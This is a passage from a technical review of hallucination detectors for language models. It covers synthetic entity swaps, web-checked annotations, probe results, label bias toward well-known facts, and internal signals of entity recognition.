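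The best classifier trained on FADE reached an F1 of 0.94 on 500 human-checked replies, but 300 of those came from FADE's own edited data. On two outside dialogue benchmarks, FADE-trained classifiers scored at most 0.55 (BEGIN) and 0.71 (FaithDial), while existing classifiers trained on logical inference scored 0.61 and 0.82. Das and colleagues explain that these benchmarks contain different kinds of errors from FADE, and they list weak transfer from the extrinsic sets as a limitation.

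Measures not trained on swaps can also respond to swaps more reliably than to real errors. FEQA, one measure that Gabriel and colleagues tested, generates questions from a summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers. On XSum, its average score fell from 28 for correct summaries to 16 after up to three entity swaps, as it should. But on 250 real summaries, its correlation with the number of errors was only 0.04. Some of this contrast comes from averaging the swap scores over hundreds of edited summaries, which hides the noise in individual scores.

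### Two explanations for poor transfer

A detector that had learned only to spot odd names would do well on swapped entities and badly on natural errors. But poor transfer alone doesn't show that a detector works this way, because it could also happen when the natural errors differ in type from the training errors. For example, a classifier that had learned to check whether each name in a summary plays the role it has in the article could still miss the Delaware sentence, because its training data contained few badly merged events.

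Results from Goyal and Durrett support this second explanation. Goyal and Durrett also trained classifiers on 2,000 real XSum summaries with human labels. The best classifier reached 79% on XSum but only 56% on CNN/DailyMail, where a classifier trained on synthetic edits reached 77%. The XSum training data was not made by swapping entities, so traces of swapping can't explain this drop. It more likely occurs because the two kinds of summary contain different errors.

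The probes from CH-Wang and colleagues give a second reason for caution. In the dialogue and restaurant tasks, the researchers edited the facts supplied with a response and left the response unchanged. For example, one response mentions "Clowns pub", and the edit removes "pub" from the list of attributes. The false response is a sentence that a person wrote as a correct one, so it contains no odd replacement name. The restaurant probe still failed on natural errors, so its failure must have another cause. That could be a trace in the edited facts, the switch from human-written to model-written text, or a difference in the errors themselves.

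A more direct test is to remove the information a detector needs to judge the claim and see how much of its score remains. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) did this in *Fact over Fiction* with a detector for Sinhala-to-English translations. They altered correct translations in five ways, including swapping an entity for another of the same type from a pool built from 2,000 sentences. They then trained a language model to mark the altered words, given the Sinhala original. The model was a good candidate for finding traces of the alterations because its earlier training had consisted of telling original words from replaced ones.

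On new translations, the detector had an F1 of 0.84 for individual tokens and an AUC of 0.97 for sentences. When Obeysekara and Jayatilleke shuffled or removed the Sinhala sentences, the AUC fell to chance. A detector that relied only on traces in the English would have kept its score, so this one must have been using the Sinhala.

This is good evidence against a surface shortcut in that detector, but entity swaps were the first edit in only about a fifth of the false translations, so it is little evidence about swaps in particular. Removing the source from a detector trained with it can also make its scores erratic, and training a separate classifier on the English alone gives firmer evidence. A translation detector also always has the right answer in its input, whereas a detector that reads a biography with no source has to rely on what its model learned in training. In that setting, traces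 may be much easier to learn than the facts.

Breaking a score down by type of error can help too. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to insert eleven types of error into correct answers from tasks such as question answering, summarization and story writing. They trained detectors on about 90,000 examples to name the type of error, mark the span and correct it. Their main model, with 14 billion parameters, told correct outputs from altered ones with 89% accuracy on a balanced, human-checked test set.

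The scores behind that average differ widely by type of error. The model had an F1 of 0.81 on fabricated entities, which don't exist, and 0.36 on factual recall errors, where an answer gets a fact wrong. One recall error in the paper lists TF-IDF, an old method for weighting words by how often they appear, as a pre-trained language model. Every name in such an answer can be real. The model often labelled recall errors as correct.

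This pattern resembles a preference for familiar names, although Xu and colleagues attribute it mainly to missing background knowledge. When they gave the model a relevant Wikipedia passage, F1 rose to 0.98 for fabricated entities but only to 0.38 for recall errors. If missing knowledge were the only problem, the passage should have helped more with recall errors, unless it often lacked the relevant fact. Confusion between similar error types also lowers these scores, so we can't tell from them how much the model relied on familiarity.

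### The case for synthetic data

The main argument for swapping entities is its low cost. Kryściński and colleagues tried to collect labels from online workers but found them too unreliable to use. Earlier researchers had needed twelve judgements per example to get good agreement. A program can make another thousand examples for almost nothing.

Developers may also have too few natural errors. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) argues that a well-designed system makes few mistakes in early development, and that software developers routinely invent test cases for problems they haven't yet seen. It accepts that natural errors are more valuable when available. On XSum, Goyal and Durrett trained a far better classifier with 2,000 human-labelled summaries than with roughly 50,000 synthetic ones.

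Swaps also come with exact spans, because the script that makes them can record which words it changed, although it can't always verify that the change made the claim false. People often disagree about where an error begins and ends, or whether there is one. When Goyal and Durrett each labelled the same 50 summaries, they agreed on what counted as an error 74% of the time.

Swapping entities also controls for topic, length and style. A swapped text shares these with its original, so none of them can predict the label if both versions are in the training data. Natural errors lack this control, because models make more mistakes about obscure subjects and, in HalluEntity, towards the end of sentences. The same control makes swaps useful for testing detectors, which a later section covers.

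Better swaps may leave fewer traces, and one way to make them is to let a language model choose the replacement. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) took popular answers from a science forum and had the model Gemma-2-27B alter them by negating a claim or replacing a term, such as changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". A second model filtered out synonyms, and people then checked whether each altered answer was coherent, false and correctly marked. In the final batch, only 57% of the replacements passed.

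The replacements that survived were hard to spot. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly located 47% of the replaced terms and 66% of the negations. When it saw the original and altered answers side by side, it chose correctly only 60% of the time. Obvious traces should have made this comparison easy. But Wang and colleagues tested models that had received only instructions. A classifier trained on thousands of Gemma's replacements might learn patterns in them, such as frequent use of certain well-known terms.

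Automatic checks may add less than human ones. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter the errors it had inserted, and rejected about 18% of them. Training on the unfiltered data lowered the detector's average F1 across error types only slightly, from 0.763 to 0.757. But the test set came from the same process, so this comparison couldn't reveal a trace that all of GPT-4o's errors share.

The table lists the main fixes and the traces that each one is likely to leave.

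| Fix | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a replacement of the same type | Places or companies where a person should be | Wrong country, period or profession |
| Draw from the source text | Names that don't belong to the topic, and much of the difference in how common names are | Familiar names in unlikely roles |
| Choose the most similar entity | Most mismatches of country, period and profession | Two names that rarely appear together |
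| Have a model choose and people check | Incoherent sentences and swaps that leave the claim true | The model's habits in choosing names |
| Edit the source and leave the response alone | Marks of editing in the response | Marks of editing in the source |
| Paraphrase the true examples or add noise to them | General signs that a program has altered the text | Anything odd about the new name itself |

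FactCC already used the last of these fixes in 2019. Its correct examples included sentences machine-translated into another language and back, and Kryściński and colleagues randomly repeated or deleted words in both true and false examples, so clumsy wording alone was a poor guide to the label. The fix did not remove implausible entity swaps such as "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

Even a perfect swap produces only errors in which one entity replaces another. To get closer to natural errors, Goyal and Durrett had a model write many paraphrases of a correct summary, took the tenth-best, and labelled any new information in it as false. On real CNN/DailyMail summaries, classifiers trained on this data scored 64% to 72%, slightly worse than those trained on swaps. On XSum, they were again close to guessing. Although a model wrote these errors, they still differed from the errors a summarizer makes.

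## Labels from web-checked model output

Training on errors that a model made by itself avoids the traces of editing, but someone then has to find those errors. Obeso and colleagues used a second language model with web search to label natural errors in thousands of long answers, so the labels depend on what a search can confirm.

### From prompt to label

The team started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual answers. Its prompts often drew vague replies, so the team built a set ten times larger, LongFact++. Most of it is 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA. The rest asks for biographies of notable people, research overviews with references, and the facts of landmark US court cases. Each prompt ends with a request for as many specific details as possible, which makes a model more likely to keep naming people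 and dates beyond those it has learned.

Models often refused to answer questions about less famous court cases, so the team used well-known ones. It also removed refusals from the biographies. Many of the errors in both groups are probably wrong details about fairly well-known subjects.

Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, then read each answer and picked out the people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. It searched for evidence for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Claude occasionally annotated text that wasn't in the answer, so a program discarded any span it couldn't find there. The team then merged the last two labels into one class, "hallucinated".

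The main training set has about 25,000 answers from five models. Some are short answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA, and their labels come from known correct answers.

### Two probes and a loss

One detector is the linear probe described earlier, which reads activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The other adds LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into the layers below the probe. The probe alone can use only what the model already computes, but the adapters let the model learn new computations for detection. The adapters also change how the model writes, so training includes a penalty to limit this change.

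Both probes learn by minimising the same loss:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σ *w*ᵢ · BCE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω · Σ BCE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ)

The first sum runs over tokens and the second over labelled spans. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is −ln *p* when the label is "hallucinated" and −ln(1 − *p*) otherwise, so it is large when *p* strongly favours the wrong label. The weight *w*ᵢ is 10 for tokens inside a labelled span and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the loss depends on every token at first and only on the highest-scoring token in each span by the end.

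Suppose a hallucinated span has three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum adds 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, mostly from the two low scores. The second adds only 0.11, because one high score is enough. If the span is supported instead, the second sum adds 2.30, because a single high score is a false alarm. The detector can lower this loss by using any token that predicts the label, whether the token reveals a wrong fact or just an unusual surname.

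### The main results

The table shows AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The uncertainty column gives the best of three scores that require no training: how improbable the model's tokens were under its own predictions, how widely it spread its probability over possible next tokens, and how much the meaning varied across repeated answers (semantic entropy). The last column gives recall at a 10% false positive rate.

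| Test set | Best uncertainty score | Linear probe | LoRA probe | LoRA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| LongFact++ | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 78% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH. Their lead over the uncertainty scores is largest on long answers, so they must be using more than the model's uncertainty about its next word. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) also found untrained signals weak on LongFact. When it split answers into separate claims, two signals from the model's internal states predicted correctness no better than guessing. It suggests that unimportant words may obscure the signal,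 and that rewording a claim changes the model's confidence in it. Scoring entities in their original wording avoids both problems.

The TriviaQA result probably overstates how well the detector works. The team asked the model each question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. This gives clean labels but removes the borderline cases.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider the probes reliable enough for production use. In one experiment, Llama-3.3-70B answered questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and stopped with an "I don't know" whenever the probe scored any token above 0.5. Without the probe, the model attempted 76% of the questions and got 28% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19% and got 50% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to about 10, and correct answers from about 21 to about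 10. The probe clearly separates right answers from wrong ones to some degree, but a detector that stopped the model on obscure subjects could produce a similar pattern.

### Where obscurity can enter the labels

The labels themselves may favour well-known facts. Obeso and colleagues did not test this, so what follows is an inference from their published design.

Suppose a little-known chemist won a medal in 1934, and only a printed yearbook records the win. A web search finds nothing, so Claude should choose "Insufficient Information", and the merged label is "hallucinated". If a famous chemist had won the same medal, many web pages would confirm it and the label would be "supported". Both claims are true, but a probe trained on these labels learns to give the first one a high hallucination score.

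The instructions also tell Claude to be sceptical of "highly specific or obscure claims" and to choose "Insufficient Information" when it can't confirm a claim from its own knowledge or its sources. This is a reasonable way to discourage guessing, but it means Claude is partly judging how obscure a claim is.

The team also audited the labels. A language model rephrased Wikipedia passages as dialogue and inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. The annotator found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It also flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out in unchanged text. The team calls this a tendency to over-flag and notes that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than ordinary model output. The audit doesn't show whether the false alarms mainly involved obscure entities.

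Such a bias could inflate a detector's score. Suppose that half of 1,000 entities are obscure and that 20% of each half are false, so obscurity is unrelated to truth. The annotator catches every false entity, but also flags 5% of the true familiar ones and 27% of the true obscure ones, for an average close to the audit's 15.8%. In total, it labels 208 obscure entities and 120 familiar ones as hallucinated. A detector that measured only obscurity would have an AUC of 0.60 against these labels and 0.50 against the truth.

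The effect is larger if obscure entities are rarer and the annotator flags all of them. With the same overall false-alarm rate, the detector's AUC could then reach about 0.74. Biased labels on this scale couldn't produce an AUC of 0.87 by themselves, but they would add to the effect of any real tendency for models to make more mistakes about obscure subjects. The false-alarm rate may also be higher on text that is harder to check than Wikipedia.

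Keeping the two merged labels separate would make the problem easier to study. By the mixture identity, if 30% of the hallucinated class were merely unverifiable, a probe with an AUC of 0.95 on those items and 0.83 on the rest would have an overall AUC of 0.87. Obeso and colleagues report only a combined AUC.

### Errors the annotator misses

The annotator correctly labelled every span it picked out that contained an inserted error, but it never picked out the other 175 inserted errors. The main tests score only the spans that the annotator picked out, so an error it overlooks doesn't count against the detector.

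If the annotator overlooks natural errors at the same rate and the LoRA probe catches none of them, the probe's recall on LongFact would be about 58% instead of 72%. The overlooked errors may also be the more plausible ones, since an annotator has less reason to check a detail that looks ordinary. That would make the test easier for a detector that relies on plausibility.

The audit can't show how often this happens, because its errors are synthetic. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes trained on inserted errors did poorly on natural ones, and an annotator's performance could also differ between the two. In the team's check on natural output, one person independently labelled 50 spans and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

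When Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 test-set answers that Claude 4 Sonnet had labelled, the AUCs of two probes rose by only about 0.01. The results therefore don't depend heavily on Sonnet's quirks. But both annotators come from the same company, so they may share a bias towards well-known facts.

### How much a labelling rule can change

The study by Valjakka and colleagues shows how much a rule about missing evidence can change the labels. Their human annotator judged that 51% of Mistral-7B's 300 answers contained a hallucination. GPT-5.4 flagged 99% when its prompt counted anything absent from the short reference answer as an error, and 59% when its prompt asked about factual correctness. A benchmark built on the stricter labels would have only three "correct" answers and 297 "hallucinated" ones, so any AUC computed from it would be almost meaningless.

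To check the cause, the researchers removed extra details from the answers and had a judge label them again under the stricter rule. The judge then wrongly flagged 23% of correct answers, down from 53%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from true details missing from the reference.

This problem should be milder for Obeso and colleagues, because a web search covers far more than a reference answer of a few words. Their annotator was also instructed to judge whether each claim was true, whereas the judge given the strict prompt was instructed not to use outside knowledge. But in both designs, missing evidence counts as an error.

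The labels also depend on which model is the judge. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same strict prompt, flagged 54% of Mistral's answers, close to the human figure, so we can't tell from a prompt alone how strictly a model will apply it. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human ones, and making sure the human labelers apply the intended rule.

The study's survey of earlier work suggests the issue is common. In several papers on hallucination detectors, an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a cut-off, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. But the study only compares labels with other labels and doesn't rescore any detector, so it doesn't show how much a published AUC would change under a better labeling rule.

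### Evidence that the probes track correctness

There are also good reasons to think the probes detect more than obscurity. The annotator's instructions require an entity to be real and "correct in the context of the sentence", so Haruki Murakami counts as hallucinated in a sentence that credits him with the 2023 Nobel Prize. A probe that scored only how well known a name is would get such cases wrong and be penalised for them in training.

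TriviaQA and MATH help check for the web-search problem because their labels come from known correct answers, so an annotator's scepticism about obscure claims can't raise a probe's score on either test. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on web-checked long answers came within 0.05 AUC of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. What they learned from the web-checked labels therefore also predicts correctness when answers are graded against known ones. The probes could still be detecting familiarity, however, since models are more likely to get trivia questions wrong when the subject is obscure.

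MATH is a better test of that explanation because its solutions contain no names to recognise. Llama-3.3-70B's linear probe still separated correct solutions from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.86. Obeso and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned a broader signal of correctness, but say this needs more study.

The signal might instead reflect difficulty or uncertainty. On Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary, had an AUC of 0.85 on MATH, about the same as the linear probe. The LoRA probe reached 0.88. Length could also help, because each solution gets the score of its highest-scoring token, and harder problems may need longer solutions. A baseline using only solution length would show how much this matters.

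The team divided the spans in Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact++ answers into categories such as people, organisations, dates and percentages. Both probes had broadly similar AUCs across the categories with at least 200 examples, so they evidently use something besides how strange a name looks. A detector that judged only strangeness should do worse on dates, because 1948 looks no stranger than 1971.

The probe could still be detecting how obscure the subject is. A model's activations at a date also carry information about the preceding text, including whom the sentence is about. A probe could therefore give high scores to every date in a passage about an obscure person and low scores to every date in a passage about a famous one. Comparing scores for true and false dates about the same person would rule this out.

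### Why transfer between models fits both explanations

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one model could find errors in another model's text. They trained a LoRA probe for each of five models, then fed it answers that the other four had written. The AUCs were typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for text from the probe's own model. They concluded that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that models share.

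This is consistent with a probe that tracks truth. The five models probably learned many of the same facts from similar text, so one model's activations could reflect a conflict between another model's claim and what the first model had learned.

Transfer between models is as consistent with a probe that tracks familiarity as with one that tracks truth. A person who rarely appears in Llama's training text probably rarely appears in Mistral's either, so the name would be unfamiliar to both models. The same annotator also labelled every model's answers under the same rules, so any bias against obscure claims would transfer too.

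The experiment rules out the explanation that the probe relies on signs of uncertainty inside the model that wrote the answer, because a probe run on another model's text has no access to that model's internal state.

Probes on larger models also did better on every model's text. We'd expect this if the probes draw on factual knowledge, since larger models generally store more facts. But larger models also recognise more names, and their LoRA adapters have more trainable weights, which the team notes may partly explain the difference. The team cites earlier work that found directions in a model's activations that indicate whether it recognises an entity. The next section examines this signal.

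### Errors with no single false entity

Even perfect labels would not solve the problem of relational errors, which are false connections between real entities. An annotator can mark a wrong birthplace, because replacing the town would correct the sentence, but other errors can't be assigned to a single name. In one span from the data, a model blames Senator Henry Jackson for the US Senate's failure to ratify a treaty. The senator and the Senate are both real, so if he did not oppose the treaty, the error is in the connection between them.

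In some of these cases, the annotator marked a whole phrase, even though it was instructed to mark the shortest possible span. Whole-phrase spans are a minority. In Llama-3.1-8B's LongFact++ answers, the median span is 5 tokens long and 90% are no longer than 13. Obeso and colleagues found that the longer spans often arose from relational errors.

Marking the phrase keeps the error in the data, but it could create another shortcut. If false spans tend to be longer than true ones, length will partly predict the label. Taking the highest token score in each span would strengthen this effect. The paper reports lengths only for all spans combined, so we can't tell whether true and false spans differ in length.

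It also doesn't give a separate AUC for relational errors. That figure would be especially useful because familiarity is least helpful for these errors. A probe could score well overall while missing most false connections between famous people and institutions if these errors were a small share of the test set.

### How HalluEntity's labels compare

Yeh and colleagues also used natural errors, but took their labels from an older dataset, FActScore. It breaks each biography into short facts and records whether the person's Wikipedia page supports each one. GPT-4o mapped these judgements onto the words of the original text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result by hand.

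Under this rule, a true detail also counts as false if the Wikipedia page leaves it out. So do facts that FActScore marks as irrelevant to the person, which make up 8.3% of the total. Obscure people often have short pages, so their biographies may contain more true details labeled false. Searching the whole web should confirm more of these details.

HalluEntity's "true entities" are also a much broader group. They include words such as "he" and "on", and the paper's examples list commas and full stops. Words outside named entities make up 74% of the text, and 18% of them are in a hallucinated span. The rate for named entities is nearly twice as high. If that rate is 33%, a program that flagged every name, date and place would have an AUC of roughly 0.58, measured per word. Llama-3-8B's token probabilities had an AUC of 0.57.

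The best result on the dataset, an AUC of 0.78, comes from a method called Focus, which scores keywords such as names, nouns and numbers and gives every other word a zero. Any false name with a positive score therefore outranks every true "he" and "on", even if Focus scores false names no higher than true ones. Yeh and colleagues observed that Focus highlights names indiscriminately, including accurate ones. An AUC computed only on names would probably be lower.

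Model size made little difference either. Focus had an AUC of 0.78 with both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. For plain token probability, the best of 17 models was phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters. A score that relied heavily on factual knowledge should generally improve with larger models, so these scores seem to depend more on the kind of word and its context.

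Obeso and colleagues avoid this problem on long answers by scoring only the spans their annotator picked out. Their AUC of 0.87 therefore comes mostly from comparing names, dates and citations with one another. This makes their test harder than HalluEntity in this respect, and the two AUCs aren't directly comparable.

### A stronger probe on the same labels

Other researchers have since trained more flexible detectors on the published labels. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. They report that AUC on LongFact answers from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false positive rate barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

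The AUCs in this paper may be unreliable, because they match the accuracies to four decimal places for all eight probe results. AUC and accuracy are different measures, so this suggests that one column repeats the other. If the figures are accuracies, they are weak evidence of detection, because most tokens in a long answer aren't hallucinated and a detector that flagged nothing would also be highly accurate. On the expanded LongFact set, the neural probe has a reported accuracy of 94% but detects only 8% of the hallucinated tokens at its chosen threshold.

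The neural probe's clearest gain is on TriviaQA, where recall at a 10% false positive rate rose from 17% to 69%. Liang and Wang scored individual tokens, while Obeso and colleagues scored whole entities, so we can't compare their figures. A higher score on web-checked labels doesn't show whether the neural probe is better at finding signs of a false claim or at reproducing the annotator's preference for well-documented facts.

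## What the model's internal signal reflects: recall of an entity or truth of the claim

A probe can use only the information in the model's activations. Researchers can study what this information is, and whether it relates to truth, by tracing a model's internal steps as it answers factual questions and comparing right answers with wrong ones.

### How a model recalls a fact

Cheang and colleagues build on a 2023 account by Mor Geva and colleagues, in which a model takes three steps to reach the right answer to a prompt such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

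1. In the early layers, the model enriches its representation of the subject. The activations at "Barack Obama" come to hold information about the man as well as the words of his name.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last token of the prompt. (Attention is the mechanism by which one position in a text draws on the activations at earlier positions.)
3. In the upper layers, the model extracts the attribute that the prompt asks for and predicts "Honolulu".

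The model can also produce a false answer through the same process, which is called an associated hallucination. Obama has strong links with Chicago, so the information that reaches the last token probably includes both Chicago and the correct city. If the model then picks Chicago, the first two steps look just as they would for a correct answer.

An unassociated hallucination, by contrast, arises when the model has little information about the subject to pass on. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, a model may have learned almost nothing about Brenda Johnston, so it completes the sentence with a city that would suit almost anyone, such as Portland.

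Some errors occur because the model has stored the right fact but fails to retrieve it, which *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares to having a name on the tip of your tongue. The paper finds that models can recognise some answers in multiple-choice tests that they can't produce on their own. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, and a detector might in principle pick up traces of the correct fact even when the model fails to recall it.

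### Sorting errors by their reliance on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested whether internal signals reflect truth or only the use of stored knowledge. They took 12,293 facts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and turned each into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, completed every sentence.

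The researchers then sorted the wrong answers with an attention-blocking test. They stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. A large change means the answer relied on the subject.

Their measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the original set of probabilities, *Q* is the set after blocking, and *M* is the average of the two, then

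JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

where KL(*P* ‖ *M*) is the average of log₂(*P*/*M*), weighted by *P*. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9. If blocking lowers this to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If blocking lowers it only to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.01 bits.

Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

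| Model | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Mistral-7B | 3,354 | 1,284 | 7,655 |

Inside Llama, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. In both, the activations at the subject's name were about equally strong, and similar amounts of information flowed from the name to the last token. The activations at the name were up to 5% weaker for unassociated errors. At the last token, unassociated errors formed their own cluster, while associated errors were mixed in with correct answers. On a standard measure of separation between groups, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that they overlap, unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers and associated errors scored 0.002.

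### How well detectors did on each kind of error

The researchers next tested several detectors on each kind of error separately. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, tested it on 200 of each, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives the AUCs for Llama.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
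| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views contain no information about what the model answered, yet their AUC on unassociated errors comes within 0.06 of the best probe's. On associated errors, they are no better than guessing. On Mistral, the last-token probe also detected unassociated errors much better than associated ones, with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.63 respectively.

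A benchmark that mixed the two kinds of error would hide most of this difference. About 84% of Llama's errors were unassociated, so the mixture identity gives the last-token probe an overall AUC of 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69, or about 0.89. This estimate is rough because the two AUCs come from separately trained probes. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on both kinds of error together, the AUC was about 0.8.

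Another experiment used refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. One version of Llama was trained to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, which was no higher than the 29.5% refusal rate for questions it had originally answered correctly.

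The version trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors and only 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

### How far the conclusion holds

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge and are a weak indicator of whether its answer is true. The contrast in the results is large and appears in both models, but there are several reasons not to treat the conclusion as settled.

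An AUC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval across the five splits, 0.66 to 0.72) is weak but well above chance, so the activations contain something that page views and answer probability lack. Some of this information may also be available from the model's output, since agreement among sampled answers reached 0.62. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) argues that a strong score from activations doesn't show that they add anything, and that researchers should compare them with a baseline that combines several kinds of information from the output. That comparison would be especially useful for associated errors.

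Part of the contrast also comes from the sorting rule. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers and associated errors were bound to respond similarly to attention blocking, because they used blocking to define the categories. As a separate check, they disturbed the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, and again found that associated errors responded like correct answers. This gives the result some support, but all of these measurements concern the same flow of information from the subject.

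The rule could affect the 0.69 as well, because researchers label an error as associated only if it relies on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below that average, and the associated errors are just like the half above it in how much they rely on the subject. A score that measured only this reliance would then rank associated errors above correct answers with an AUC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The real probe may not work this way, but the 0.69 isn't firm evidence that it is sensitive to truth. Researchers could test this by comparing associated errors only with correct answers that also pass the cut-off.

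Relying on a subject's name is also different from recalling facts about the person. A name often hints at someone's sex, language or country. A model that gives someone with a Japanese-sounding name a father with a Japanese first name is using the subject's name, even if it has stored no facts about the family. Blocking attention to the name cuts off both the hints and any stored facts, so the test can't show which the model used.

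The study tested two base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short prompts, and Cheang and colleagues list the restriction to short factual completions as a limitation. Its four relations don't include place of birth, so the Obama example illustrates the idea but wasn't one of the tested questions. In long answers, an entity-level probe reads the activations at the answer itself. The activations at "Chicago" might reveal a conflict with what the model has learned about Obama, even if the activations before it did not.

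### Features for known and unknown entities

The idea that a detector might be measuring familiarity draws heavily on a study of what happens when a model reads a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in two Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. (Oscar Obeso later led the work on web-checked labels.)

They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Each feature, often called a latent, has a direction in the space of activations and is inactive on most text.

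The team collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about their attributes. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The team dropped the entities in between. For each feature, it then calculated

*s* = (share of known entities on which the feature is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

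A feature with a high *s* is a candidate for recognising known entities, and one with a very negative *s* is a candidate for recognising unknown ones. To find features that worked for all four entity types, the team ranked each feature by its worst result across the types. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the invented film "20 Angry Men", while the top "known" feature was active on the correct versions.

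These features also affected behaviour. When the team added a large amount of the "unknown" feature to the activations, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refused to answer almost every question about unknown entities. Adding the same feature also made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" feature made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

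The features are also linked to the second step of recall, in which parts of the attention mechanism extract an entity's attributes. Some of these parts attended more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention, even for known entities.

Recognition of this kind can't by itself separate a true claim from a false one. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at "Barack Obama" are identical whether the sentence goes on to say he was born in Honolulu or Chicago. Both cities are also well known, so a recognition feature would probably have similar values at the end of either sentence. But models make more mistakes about unfamiliar entities, so a probe that used the feature would still score well on many test sets.

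Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature more closely related to whether an answer is correct. After excluding refusals, they compared activations in a chat version of Gemma 2B just before correct and incorrect answers, and one feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.73. The feature was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". This suggests that it represents unknown things in general, so it would help detect errors that come from uncertainty but would be less useful when a model is confidently wrong. Some of the 0.73 may also come from familiarity, because the test combined well-known and obscure entities.

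### Does the model use these features?

A later audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026), casts doubt on part of this account, although it reproduced the main findings on Gemma 2 2B. On 800 held-out entities, the "known" feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.87, and the "unknown" feature did so with an AUC of 0.75. Adding a large amount of the "unknown" feature raised the share of questions about unknown entities that the model left unanswered from 33% to 79%.

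But that intervention pushed the feature far beyond any value it normally takes. When Che and Li set it near the top of its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

They also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. If the feature explained why the model declines to answer, giving a known entity the value from an unknown one should make the model decline about as often as it does for unknown entities. The swap reproduced only 12% of the difference for the "unknown" feature and 5% for the "known" one, and neither result was clearly above zero.

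Another of their tests used two names for the same thing, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Gemma's accuracy was 11 percentage points higher when the question used the common name. Copying all the activations from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it.

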